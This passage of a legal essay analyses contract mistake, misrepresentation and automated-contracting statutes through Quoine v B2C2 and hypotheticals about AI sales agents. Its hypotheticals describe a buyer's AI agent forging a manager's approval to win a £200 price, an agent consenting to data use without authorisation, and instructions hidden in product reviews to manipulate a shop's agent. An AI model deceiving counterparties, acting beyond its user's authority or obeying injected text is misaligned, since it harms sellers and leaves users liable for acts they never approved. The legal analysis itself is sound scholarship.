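Quoine ran an online exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. An exchange needs a steady supply of offers to buy and sell, and Quoine made most of them itself, through a program that took its prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program to match. The program stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and nobody got a warning because the alert was switched off. Over the next six days, customers used up most of the orders that remained.

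B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange with software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It couldn't run without a starting price, so Boonen programmed it to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each when there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04. He had started with a much higher fallback price, then cut it to 50 and finally to 10. Offers at the fallback price apparently went out regularly, and other traders ignored them because they could get ether far more cheaply.

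Late on 19 April, the exchange's software calculated from a nearly empty list of orders that two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a trader named Yu Tomita, no longer had enough collateral for the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether at the best available price to repay their loans. Once it had used up the cheaper offers, the best price was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12. Pulsar had only some 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange had sold about 3,000 on its behalf.

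At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine reversed the trades that day, and B2C2 sued.

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible. Quoine pointed to a notice on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but it had never told customers that the notice changed their contracts. Its main remaining defence was unilateral mistake. It argued that Pulsar and Tomita had expected to trade near the market price and that B2C2 must have known this. Quoine was not a party to the trades, but the appeal judges assumed, without deciding, that it could rely on its customers' mistake.

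### The programmer's state of mind

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. If a court considered only what people knew at that moment, anyone who traded by software would be immune to this defence. Quoine therefore asked the trial judge to imagine that the parties had met on a trading floor and to consider what they would have realised there. Simon Thorley, the judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), called this artificial because everyone involved had chosen to trade by computer. He considered instead what Boonen knew and intended when he wrote the relevant part of the program.

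Four of the five appeal judges agreed with him and developed the test. B2C2's software was deterministic, so it could do only what Boonen had written it to do. The majority therefore judged the offers by his reasons for writing it that way. They also extended the period in which his knowledge counts, so that it runs from the writing of the program until the contract forms. If Boonen had learned of the breakdown on 18 April and left the software running to profit, his knowledge would have counted against B2C2.

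The majority then asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept an offer at the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of the mistake. They found that he had neither the knowledge nor the intention. He had set the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in freak conditions. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. Thorley had found Boonen's choice of price the most troubling part of the case, but had called it opportunistic, not sinister.

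The majority worded the test in two ways that could produce different results. In one passage, the programmer must know that *only* a mistaken party would accept. In the next, it is enough that he foresaw that a mistake *might* arise and designed the program to exploit it. Suppose a programmer writes a bot to look for misprinted prices, but it also buys goods in genuine clearance sales. He has the required state of mind under the second version but may not under the first. The second is the better rule, because hardly any price is so low that only a mistake could explain it. The majority applied the first to Boonen, but he probably lacked the required state of mind under either.

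The majority also held that Pulsar and Tomita had made the wrong kind of mistake. The two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, whereas Thorley had treated their mistake as one about the price, which is a term of the contract. The majority noted that the exchange had placed orders to buy at the best available price and had bought at that price, and that B2C2's software had offered the price that Boonen chose. They compared the customers to Statoil, whose analyst had used the wrong date in his calculations.

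This reasoning supports the argument that an owner whose AI sales agent undercharges is mistaken only about her software. But the reasoning depends on both programs having worked as intended, and the agent that sold the £1,000 machine for £200 did not keep to its limit.

Quoine lost the contract claim but did not have to hand over the bitcoin. Thorley had refused to order Quoine to do so because bitcoin had risen so much in value by the time he gave judgment. B2C2 was therefore left to claim damages.

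### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, was the fifth member of the panel. He agreed that the trades were not void at common law, but he would have let Quoine set them aside in equity, the more flexible route the same court had described in the printer case. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Boonen's company was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen could see that nothing in the wider market explained the price, and his email showed that he recognised a breakdown.

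Lord Mance wrote, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". His main complaint was that the programmer test leaves out the evidence that courts normally find most useful. In the hare-skins case, the buyer's knowledge of how traders were quoting prices at the time showed that he knew of the mistake. Boonen had finished setting his fallback price by June 2016, ten months before the trades, and could not have known what the market would look like on the night.

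Lord Mance also considered an exchange that had done nothing wrong. If a mouse ate through a cable and caused the same trades, the majority's test would still bind the customers to them. He thought keeping a benefit after recognising an obvious error could be as unconscionable as helping to cause it. Equity could also protect innocent third parties. B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin before Quoine reversed the trades, but nobody argued that this should stop the court from undoing them.

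The majority replied that the traders had agreed to a system in which nobody got a last look at the terms. They could have bargained for a right to review each trade but had not, and the judges would not give them one afterwards. Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025), in *Contract Law and Technological Disruption*, also treat the decision to rely on technology as the central point of the case. The majority said the email showed only what Boonen thought after the trades, and that a man whose trap had worked would be unlikely to react with alarm.

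That reply is persuasive for an exchange, where professionals trade at high speed and one trade may depend on another, but less so for a shop that still has the machine in its warehouse. Lord Mance's test, however, becomes harder to apply as the price becomes more believable. No sensible trader could explain a price 250 times the going rate, but 80% off a machine may have an innocent explanation.

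### What the critics say

Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik criticised the trial decision in *Unpicking a Fin(e)tech Mess* (2019), before the appeal judges ruled. They argued that Thorley had confused what the programmer knew with what he was trying to do, and so turned the law of mistake into a weak version of the law of deceit. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to foresee a particular future mistake. They preferred the imaginary meeting that Thorley had rejected, and Lord Mance's test is close to it.

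Low and Mik illustrated the problem by reversing the printer case, so that a person listed the $66 printers by mistake and the buyers used software to order them. The buyers' programmers could not have known about that mistake when they wrote the software, so the buyers would apparently keep their printers. The majority answered that a programmer need foresee only the type of mistake, not its details.

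That answer works for some software. A person who writes a bot to order hundreds of anything listed at under 2% of its normal price surely expects to catch errors. But a bot that buys anything at half price will catch both errors and ordinary sales, and its programmer can truthfully say that he wanted the sales. The majority's rule therefore has more effect than Low and Mik feared, but it does not cover a wide range of profitable mistakes.

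Dhanoa accepts the result but thinks the judges should not have looked only at the programmer. When a lawyer drafts a contract for a client, a court asks what the client wanted, so it should also ask what a business told its programmer to do. A business may buy a ready-made program because it is good at exploiting other people's mistakes, a use its programmer never considered. Boonen was both director and programmer, so the difference did not affect B2C2. The majority partly met this objection by including the knowledge of whoever runs the software, at least where that person learns of a mistake and lets the software continue.

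Cheong and Zou (2025), in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, report that most commentators find the majority's approach restrictive. Alexander Loke defends it because he thinks that limiting the defence to mistakes about terms follows naturally from the objective theory. Before either judgment, Ooi (2018), in *Contracts Formed by Software*, proposed a broadly similar rule, under which people are bound by what their software represents unless the other party knows of the mistake. This rule is easy to apply to a human buyer, but if the buyer also uses software, a court still has to decide whose knowledge counts as the buyer's.

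Cheong and Zou would rely more on statutes against unconscionable conduct, such as an Australian law that can apply to a whole "system of conduct". That law would suit a case against a company that sells bots designed to trick shops, because a court could examine the design without proof of what anyone knew about one sale. It seems less suited to a case against a shopper who used such a bot once.

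### When nobody chose the offer

The majority's reasoning depended on B2C2's software being deterministic. Thorley had expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have "a mind of their own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* (Tan, 2022) examines systems that the majority's reasoning does not cover, namely neural networks that keep learning after their release. These networks continue to adjust their weights, the numbers that determine how much each input counts, so they may answer the same question differently next month. Even their programmers may be unable to explain why. Tan excludes networks with fixed weights, since these should in theory always give the same answer.

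A shop's language model may fit neither description. Its weights are usually fixed, but it typically picks each word partly at random from several likely ones, so two buyers who type the same message can get different prices. The shop could reduce this randomness, but that would not help a court much in deciding what anyone knew. The majority could trace B2C2's offers to a figure that Boonen had typed for reasons he could explain, but nobody at the company that trained the language model chose the £200 price for the machine, even if the model offers that price every time.

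How well the programmer test works depends on whether a person chose the rule that produced the offer, not on whether the program is random. A shop could write a simple program that gives each customer a random discount of up to 10%. The program is not deterministic, but its author knows exactly what it may offer, so the test would work well enough. It would work badly for a language model that always gave the same answer, because no person chose the rule that produced that answer.

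Cheong and Zou add that many systems combine both kinds of software. An AI sales agent may use a language model to converse and ordinary code to take payment. A court could then apply the programmer test to the checkout but would need a different test for the conversation.

### Whose mind could a court examine?

The question matters to a court only if the buyer's side is automated. When a person manipulates a shop's bot, the relevant knowledge is his, and the chat log records what he typed. Low and Mik point out that the real printer case did not raise this problem, because the mistake was on the automated side.

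If the buyer sends an AI agent instead, a court could look to its developer's knowledge, but that is usually the least useful evidence. A company that trains a model for millions of people knows that language models can trick one another, but it knows nothing about the £1,000 machine. If its general knowledge were enough, sellers could challenge almost any bargain that the model obtained. But if a developer builds a bot specifically to push shops' agents below their limits, that purpose is strong evidence under the majority's test.

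A court could also look to the knowledge of the business that deploys the agent. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) compares a business's bot to a builder's hammer. On that comparison, the bot's acts are the business's own, but the business may still not know what the bot did. A company's purchasing department can at least say how it configured the agent, what tests it ran and whether earlier sales had gone wrong. When a shopper uses a consumer app, however, the business that deploys the agent is not a party to the purchase.

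The knowledge of the person who gave the instruction is a better test, for the reason Dhanoa gives about clients and lawyers. That instruction is usually in writing. Someone who tells the agent to find shops whose bots will sell below their limits plainly has mistakes in mind, but "Get me the best price you can" doesn't suggest that.

*Acting with AI* (2026) analyses a comparable problem in the law of tort, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. In its example, a user asks an agent to arrange speaking opportunities or meetings at Davos, and the agent agrees to a five-figure sponsorship payment. A court would examine the instruction, the negotiation and any warnings or requests for approval. The user's liability would depend on whether he controlled or knowingly approved the means. That is a sensible limit on liability for damages, but it should not decide whether a person may keep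 a bargain. A buyer who has to give up a £200 machine loses only a windfall if he gets his money back and has spent nothing in reliance on the deal.

Finally, a court could treat the agent's records as the user's knowledge. The law usually treats what an employee learns on the job as known to the employer in a similar way. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) rejects the old description of AI agents as machines that simply respond to their programming, because these agents can already deceive people and strategically withhold information. A court would need to decide only that a user who benefits from the agent's work must also accept what its records show, not that the program has a mind.

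### Two agents and no knowing human

In case (d) of the £1,000 machine, the buyer tells his agent to get the best price it can, gives it access to his bank card and goes to bed. His agent haggles the shop's agent down to £900, then records in its log that the shop's agent won't go lower without a manager's approval. It writes a message in the manager's name approving £200, the shop's agent accepts it, and the sale goes through. The next morning the owner refuses to deliver, and the buyer reads the log for the first time.

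If the rule requires actual knowledge, the buyer probably keeps his bargain, at least under the law of mistake. He knew nothing when the contract was made, and the majority in *Quoine* disregarded what Boonen learned the next morning. The buyer would have lost if he had typed the same message himself, so he improved his legal position by handing the work to software and not watching it. The main exception is wilful blindness. If his agent had forged approvals before and he left it running, he had a real reason to suspect that it would do so again.

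A single request for approval could also change the result. If the agent had shown him the £200 price and the forged message before it paid, he would have had actual knowledge in the ordinary way. If it had shown him only the price, a court would have to decide whether an 80% discount was enough to make him realise that something was wrong.

Under a constructive knowledge test, the result depends on how a court describes the buyer's position. The court could compare him to a reasonable person who was asleep, who would have known no more than he did, or to one who had read the messages sent in his name and would have seen the forgery at once. The second comparison is fairer if he could easily have checked the messages before payment, and harder to defend if the two agents finished in nine seconds. Under the UN's model law on automated contracting, the treatment of some unexpected acts also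 depends on what the other party knew or should have known, so a court applying it may face the same difficulty.

In Singapore, the owner would have to show both constructive knowledge and impropriety based on facts the buyer actually knew. Lord Mance's approach would not require proof of that impropriety. Anyone who learned how the price came about would see that the shop never meant to charge it, and the buyer would be acting unconscionably if he still insisted on the machine.

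If the agent's records count as the buyer's knowledge, the owner wins easily. The table shows how the three rules would treat different conduct by the buyer's agent when nobody had read the conversation before the sale.

| What the buyer's agent did | Actual knowledge | Constructive knowledge | Agent's records imputed to buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept asking, and recorded nothing suspicious | Buyer wins | Buyer probably wins | Buyer probably wins |
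| Kept asking, and recorded that the price was probably a fault | Buyer wins | Depends on whether he should have read the records | Seller wins |
| Lied about a rival's quote | Buyer wins | Buyer probably wins | Buyer probably wins |
| Forged the manager's approval | Buyer wins | Depends on whether he should have read the messages | Seller wins |

As with a human buyer, the lie about a rival's quote does not by itself show that the agent had registered a pricing error. The owner might have a separate complaint that the lie or the forgery deceived her shop.

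When a buyer uses an agent, the choice between these rules matters most in places like England and Singapore, where a mistaken seller's case normally depends on what the buyer knew. It matters less in California and Germany, where a seller can sometimes escape the contract even if the buyer didn't know about the mistake.

Imputing an agent's records would close that gap, but those records may be unreliable or missing. A language model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer or include things it made up. An agent might also note "possible pricing error" beside every discount it finds, which would make the note weak evidence about any particular discount. The messages the agent sent and received are better evidence than its commentary on them. Imputing records would also give users a reason to choose agents that keep none, so courts would need to be willing to draw conclusions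 against someone who had arranged for the records to disappear.

The same rule could also hurt the shop, whose agent had the £900 limit in its instructions when it agreed to £200. If the agent's records count as the owner's knowledge, she apparently knew that she was selling below her limit and made no mistake. In the forgery case she can answer that her agent had also recorded a manager's approval, which was false, but she has no such answer if the buyer's agent merely kept asking. A court could avoid this by judging the owner's mistake by the limit she set, while using the buyer's agent's records to judge what the buyer may fairly claim. The difference is justifiable because the first question is what she meant to charge and the second is whether he can rely on the price his agent obtained.

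## What do statutes on automated contracting say about unexpected acts?

In the late 1990s, legislatures began writing rules for contracts made by software, and the standard example was a factory's computer reordering parts. Most of these rules establish that a contract can exist even though nobody reviewed it, and leave errors to the ordinary law of mistake. A few little-known provisions directly address errors by software, but none would clearly cover the sale of the £1,000 machine for £200.

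### What the main American statutes settle

Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in June 2000. Proskauer, an American law firm, quotes section 101(h), which stops a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it. An electronic agent is a program that acts without a person reviewing its actions at the time. Under this rule, a seller could not escape a sale just by showing that she was asleep when her AI sales agent made it.

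The rule applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and the Act contains no test for attribution. According to TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents, the Senate report on an earlier version of the bill treated attribution as a matter for existing common law. That caused little trouble while programs did exactly what somebody had specified. TinyFish contrasts those programs with an AI agent in a recent experiment, which researchers told to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent also consented, without the user's authorisation, to the use of the user's data for personalised advertising, because it had concluded that this step was necessary.

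State law covers attribution in more detail. Every state except New York has adopted, with minor variations, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 template from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. New York's statute doesn't mention electronic agents, but Proskauer thinks a court there might apply E-SIGN or look to UETA for guidance.

Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under the official comments, this includes the acts of the person's electronic agent, which the comments describe as a tool. Section 14 provides that two electronic agents can make a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. A person can also make a contract with an electronic agent by doing something that he knows, or has reason to know, will cause the agent to complete the deal. The Massachusetts Legislature's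 *Automated transactions; contracts* is one state's version of section 14 and follows it closely.

In case (c), the buyer posed as the shop's manager. Section 9 does not attribute the forged approval to the manager, because the buyer wrote it. But it probably does attribute the message agreeing to £200 to the shop, because the shop's own agent sent it. The owner can still dispute that message's effect, which under section 9 depends on the context and surrounding circumstances. A court would almost certainly consider the buyer's forgery as one of those circumstances.

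UETA's comments answer the objection that nobody at the shop intended the sale by stating that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". Proskauer points out that this assumes the programmer and the user want the same thing. A developer could build a shopping agent that favours a preferred retailer even when the user could get a better deal elsewhere. The same problem arises when a shop rents its chatbot, because the company that trained the model wanted it to be agreeable, while the shop wanted it to protect its profit margin.

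The commissioners anticipated that artificial intelligence might one day produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and wrote that courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. They didn't suggest what a court should do if such an agent went wrong.

### A right for people who mistype

Section 10 of UETA has a rule on errors, but it protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's machine. Suppose a shopper wants one item, types 10, and the checkout takes the order without giving him a chance to correct it. He can undo the order if he promptly tells the shop, follows its reasonable instructions for returning anything he received, and has not benefited from the goods. He does not have this right if a confirmation screen let him correct the number.

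Sellers as well as buyers have the right under section 10. Zack Giacomelli was selling a car when he dealt with the Toronto dealer's chatbot. If a seller in his position, in a state with UETA, had typed $2,000 instead of $20,000 and had no chance to correct it, he could have used that right.

The owner of the £1,000 machine cannot use the rule in section 10, because she did not mistype anything while dealing with another person's software. The official comments call an error by an electronic agent a "system error" and normally leave it to the law of mistake. Being a sole trader would not change this, since the rule depends on who made the error, not on the size of the business.

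Another part of section 10 could help some businesses. It applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors, such as a telephone call to confirm an order. If a price is garbled in transmission and one party skips a call that would have revealed the error, a party that followed the procedure can avoid the error's effect. Regular trading partners might make such an agreement, but few shoppers would. This part also covers only errors in transmission between the parties. The £200 offer reached the buyer exactly as the shop's agent wrote it, so the error arguably happened before transmission.

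The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets the right more broadly, suggesting that people may avoid purchases made by their own AI agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. That is hard to reconcile with the statutory text. In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and his agent buys a pair for £250. He gave a clear instruction and made no error, so the mistake looks like a system error. He is in much the same position as the machine's owner, whose agent also ignored a price limit, and he too would need to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

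### The defences that UETA left out

TinyFish reports that a working group sent UETA's drafters a preliminary memorandum in 1999. It proposed treating an agent's operations as the acts of its user, but with defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". TinyFish gives the memorandum only one sentence, so it does not explain how far each defence would have gone or why the drafters did not adopt the list.

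UETA handles some of the same problems differently. It treats malfunction as a system error, which the law of mistake covers. A business can answer a claim based on a hacker's message by showing that the message was not its act, and the comments mention security procedures as evidence of this. UETA has no separate defence for a program that behaves unpredictably.

A hijacking defence might have helped the owner in case (c), because the buyer got her agent to follow his instructions as if they were hers, although he did not break into her system. Under UETA as it stands, she has to describe the same events as a mistake or a fraud.

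A general defence for unpredictable operation would have been much too broad. Most deployed language models are somewhat unpredictable, so a shop could have used the defence to escape almost any bargain it regretted, including one with an honest customer. The UN's later model law avoids this problem by also taking into account what the customer knew.

### Relief for "electronic mistake"

The same commissioners drafted another template, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), for deals in software and digital information. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it. Its section 206 appears in the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000) and in Maryland Statutes' *Offer and Acceptance* (2023). The section recognises contracts between two electronic agents but lets a court "grant appropriate relief if the operations resulted from fraud, electronic mistake,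 or the like".

This is close to what the machine's owner needs in case (d), where an AI agent spoke for the buyer. If the shop had sold a software licence in Virginia, she could have called the forged approval fraud. She could also have argued that a sale below her limit was an electronic mistake, even if the buyer's agent had merely persisted. The section does not require the buyer to have known anything. The phrase "appropriate relief" also seems to let a court cancel the sale on condition that she pays an honest buyer's expenses, much as German law would require.

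Section 206 is far less useful in cases (a) to (c), because its power to grant relief covers only deals between two electronic agents. A different part of the section applies when a person deals with a program. It excludes from the contract any term the person supplied if he had reason to know that the program could not react to it.

That rule has a surprising effect on facts like the British customer's. He typed his 80% code into the comments box after the checkout had rejected it, so he had reason to know that the checkout could not react to it there. If UCITA had applied, placing the order might have made a contract without the discount. He could have found himself owing the full price instead of a fifth of it. His best reply would be that the chatbot had already agreed to the discount, so the comment only repeated an existing term. (UCITA would not in fact have applied, since this was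 a British sale and apparently one of ordinary goods.)

The rule suits a checkout but not a conversation with a language model. An older ordering system ignores a note saying "I accept, but only at half price", whereas a language model can read the note and may agree to it. AI sales agents usually cause trouble by accepting terms they should have refused.

Connecticut has a stricter rule for leases of goods. *Electronic contracting; formation* (Connecticut General Statutes, 2016) recognises a lease made by two electronic agents "unless the operations resulted from fraud, electronic mistake or the like". A lease that falls under this exception never comes into existence, whereas in Virginia the parties have a contract and a court may grant relief.

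That is harsh on an honest customer. Suppose a builder's software hires a digger from a hire firm's software, and a fault in the firm's system halves the rate. The builder has no reason to notice and turns down another digger. Read literally, the section leaves him without a lease, however reasonably he relied on it, and doesn't provide for compensation. It also doesn't define "electronic mistake", so his best argument may be that the term doesn't cover a program that worked properly but used a wrong figure.

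### The UN's model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws that countries can enact. It adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting on 11 July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. UNCITRAL (2025) published the Model Law with a guide for legislators and judges. Unlike UETA, the Model Law expressly covers systems that are not deterministic.

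Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, a system's actions are attributed by any procedure the parties have agreed on. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide suggests looking for the person with the strongest link to the action, by considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

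Under that approach, the Chevrolet dealer would be responsible for the one-dollar Tahoe offer. Fullpath supplied the chatbot and OpenAI made the underlying model, but the dealer was using the chatbot to sell cars. The Model Law does not affect any claim the dealer might have against its supplier.

Article 7 also prevents a business from denying attribution solely because the result was unexpected. But attribution does not decide whether the business has to honour the deal. The guide states that attributing an action to a person is separate from deciding what that person knew or what legal consequences follow. In case (d), a court could therefore treat the forged approval as the buyer's act without assuming that he knew about it.

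UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to determine a person's state of mind when a machine had acted for them. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which the person put it into operation. The majority in *Quoine* did something similar when they examined why Maxime Boonen had written his trading software as he did. UNCITRAL eventually left the matter to judges, because national laws treat people's knowledge and intentions in so many different ways.

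### When can a buyer not rely on an unexpected action?

Article 8 does deal directly with unexpected actions. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated system's action if two conditions are met:

- The expectation condition: the party responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The knowledge condition: the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the responsible party did not expect it.

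A court has to judge the expectation condition objectively, as things stood when the system acted, so the owner must prove more than her own surprise. The guide lists the type of transaction, trade customs and the parties' earlier dealings as relevant. Information about how the software works may also count, but the guide accepts that a user might not understand it well enough for it to be decisive. That could protect a small shopkeeper who couldn't understand the technical documents his supplier sent him.

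The knowledge condition includes constructive knowledge, so a buyer can fail it by missing what a reasonable person in his situation would have noticed. Article 8 is more favourable to sellers on this point than the rule in Singapore or the one the judge preferred in Longley's betting case, both of which require actual knowledge for a contract to be void. The guide does not explain whether the test takes into account that a buyer was asleep while his agent did the shopping.

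According to the guide, Article 8 is mainly about non-deterministic AI systems. It covers a system that works as designed but produces an unexpected output, as well as programming errors, transmission errors and "third-party interference". Hiding instructions in a product review, in the hope that the shop's agent will read them and cut its prices, seems a clear example of such interference when an outsider does it. A customer who buys at the lower price may be innocent, in which case the knowledge condition would protect him.

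A buyer who forges the manager's approval is a party to the sale, not a third party. The article still seems to apply to him, since it covers any unexpected action, whatever the cause. But it has no separate rule for a buyer who deliberately caused the error, so the court would have to ask the same two questions about him as about a buyer who only found it.

Article 8 also leaves much of the practical outcome to national law. It provides that the buyer is "not entitled to rely on" the action, but does not make the contract void or voidable. The guide explains that this may defeat either the whole contract or a particular term. If it defeats only the £200 price, a court still has to decide whether there is a sale at some other price. The article doesn't cover the return of goods, the position of somebody who has bought them from the first buyer, compensation for a buyer's wasted expenses,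 or who has to prove what.

In the text annexed to its 2024 report, UNCITRAL printed all of Article 8 in square brackets because it is optional. Some of those involved thought it unnecessary and worried that it would interfere with national contract law. The guide concedes that the article departs from UNCITRAL's usual policy of applying the same rules whatever medium the parties use. If a human clerk quoted £200 by mistake, only the ordinary law of mistake would apply, but if software did so, the buyer might also have to deal with Article 8. This is a fair objection, although the difference matters less because Article 8 preserves the ordinary rules.

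### Where does the Model Law apply?

No country appears to have enacted the Model Law yet. UNCITRAL's (2026) September overview of its texts records no enactment, but it has no column for the Model Law, so an enactment might not appear there. A country that enacts the Model Law can omit Article 8.

An older UN treaty, the 2005 Electronic Communications Convention, is in force, but its Article 14 covers input errors made by a person dealing with an automated system, much like UETA's section 10. If the system gave the person no chance to correct the error, they may be able to withdraw the part of the message containing the error. The overview lists 21 parties to the Convention, including Singapore but not the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia, Canada or Germany. Even where the Convention applies, Article 14 would not help a shop whose own software had offered the wrong price.

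Kern's *From Code to Consent* describes a law in the United Arab Emirates that gives "modern technological means" legal capacity while making the business owner liable for what they do. UNCITRAL, by contrast, avoided suggesting that software has a legal personality or a will of its own. Kern adds that two countries may both accept contracts made by AI but treat an unexpected declaration differently, so the seller might be able to withdraw it in only one of them.

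Many countries have no statute on the subject. Kern reports that the prevailing view in Germany treats AI as its user's tool, and that some writers justify this view by arguing that a person who puts an AI system to work has a general intention that covers everything the system does. This conveniently explains why a contract exists, but if the owner intended whatever her agent might say, she could find it harder to undo the contract under section 119 of the Civil Code by claiming that she never wanted to declare a price of €200. A court could avoid this difficulty by reading the general intention as limited to prices within the range she had set.

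### Applying Article 8 to the 80% discount

If Britain had enacted Articles 7 and 8 before the customer talked the small shop's chatbot into 80% off, the chatbot's offer would count as the owner's action under Article 7, because he was using the chatbot to serve his customers. Article 8's knowledge condition would probably count against the customer, because after an hour of coaxing and a rejected code, a reasonable person would have realised that the owner did not expect his website to give such a large discount.

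The expectation condition is harder to apply, because the result depends on how precisely a court describes the action. Almost nobody could have predicted that this chatbot would invent this code for this customer, so nearly every seller satisfies the condition if the court asks about the exact output. But by early 2026 most people who ran a chatbot could have known that such programs sometimes make things up, so hardly any seller satisfies it if the court asks whether the chatbot might say something false.

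The guide does not solve this problem. It records a statement made during the drafting that an action is unexpected if the party, had it known of the action from the outset, would not have made the contract or would have made it only on fundamentally different terms. Every seller who has badly undercharged can claim this, because the definition depends on what the seller wanted rather than on what she could have foreseen.

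A better test would be whether the owner could reasonably have expected an unauthorised discount of roughly this size from a system doing this job. The British owner has a good case under this test, because he had apparently never told his chatbot to negotiate and it had caused him no earlier problems.

The owner's case would quickly weaken if he left the chatbot running unchanged and a second customer got 80% off in the same way a week later, because he would then know that his software could do this. He might be unable to satisfy the expectation condition even if the second customer had read about the first customer's methods and copied them.

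A seller who lets an AI sales agent set prices could fail this test from the beginning. The owner of the £1,000 machine might have chosen one of the models that sold below cost in over a third of Liu and colleagues' test negotiations. If she set its price limit only in its written instructions, a court could well decide that she should have expected a sale below £900. The court might be more reluctant to decide that she should have expected a sale at £200 obtained with a forged approval, which is a different risk from ordinary haggling.

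Because Article 8 requires both conditions, it does not help a seller who fails the expectation condition, even against a buyer who forged the manager's approval. The knowledge condition already protects every buyer who had no reason to suspect a problem, so the expectation condition makes a difference only when the buyer knew, or should have known, that the seller had not expected the sale.

This is defensible when both sides were merely careless, because an owner who ignored an obvious risk was probably in a better position to prevent the loss than a buyer who was slow to notice an odd price. It is much harder to defend when the buyer knew exactly what was happening. It also produces an odd result as manipulation becomes more common, because each well-publicised trick makes the next one easier for a seller to expect. A country that enacts Article 8 could avoid this by dropping the expectation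 condition when the buyer had actual knowledge.

The law of mistake often gives careless sellers more protection than Article 8 does. The Californian court in *Donovan* released a dealer that had failed to check its advertisement, because the dealer had acted in good faith. English courts concentrate on what the buyer knew. Since Article 8 leaves national rules in place, the machine's owner could fail under Article 8 and still win under a national rule. Against the forger, she could also rely on the law of fraud, under which a liar usually cannot escape liability by showing that the victim was careless to believe the lie.

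## Does it matter that the buyer caused the error?

The Singapore buyers found a wrong price that one of the seller's employees had put on a website, whereas the buyer of the £1,000 machine caused the wrong price himself by what he typed to the shop's AI sales agent. American courts can treat the fact that the buyer caused the mistake as a reason to release the seller from the contract under the law of mistake. The law of misrepresentation and fraud has separate rules for people who cause others' mistakes by deceiving them.

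Those rules could spare the owner from having to show that she was mistaken about the price and not just about her software. But she would have to show that the buyer said something false, or did something equivalent, and that this caused the sale. That is difficult when she was asleep and the buyer dealt only with a program.

### What counts as a misrepresentation

Sections 159 to 164 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts set out the American rules on misrepresentation, which is an assertion that doesn't match the facts. Hiding a fact counts as denying it. So does staying silent about it in some situations, chiefly when fair dealing requires a party to speak and he knows that doing so would correct the other party's mistake about a basic assumption.

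A misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false and intends it to secure the other side's agreement. It is material if it would probably persuade a reasonable person, or if the speaker knows it will probably persuade this listener. The second test suits language models well. A message headed "manager override" might not fool a sensible shop assistant, but a buyer who has read that such messages work on chatbots knows that this one may well work too.

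Under section 164, the contract is voidable if a fraudulent or material misrepresentation induced the victim to agree and the victim was justified in relying on it. Under section 163, there was no agreement at all, but only if the misrepresentation concerned the nature or essential terms of the deal and the victim had no reasonable chance to learn them, as when a man signs a guarantee because somebody has told him it is a receipt. Section 164 fits better here because the shop's agent had the terms, a machine for £200. The sale is therefore only voidable, which protects anyone who has innocently bought the machine from the buyer.

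The victim's gullibility is seldom a defence. In the English case of *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a man agreed to join a solicitor's practice and buy the solicitor's house after the solicitor overstated the practice's income. The solicitor had offered to show him papers that could have revealed the truth, but he didn't read them. The Court of Appeal still let him out of the purchase.

### Can anyone deceive a machine?

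An English judge said in 1903 that to deceive is "to induce a man to believe that a thing is true which is false". An ordinary checkout has no beliefs, and few judges would want to decide whether a language model does. Young sees a difficulty when software makes a false statement, and the same difficulty arises when software receives one, because the statement must induce the other *party* to make the contract.

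Payment law has a similar problem. British banks must often reimburse customers whom fraudsters have tricked into authorising a payment. In *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, Coyle points out that if a fraudster tricks a customer's AI agent instead, the payment may still count as authorised even though the customer exercised no real judgement. Coyle thinks concepts such as deception and reasonable care fit this situation awkwardly because they were made for human behaviour.

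Nineteenth-century criminal courts avoided the problem by asking whether the machine's owner had consented, not whether anyone had fooled the machine. PastPaperHero's *Regina v. Hands* summarises an 1887 case in which a man put a worthless slug into a vending machine and took a cigarette. The court held that this was larceny, an old name for theft. The owner had agreed to part with cigarettes only for real coins, so he still owned the one the man took.

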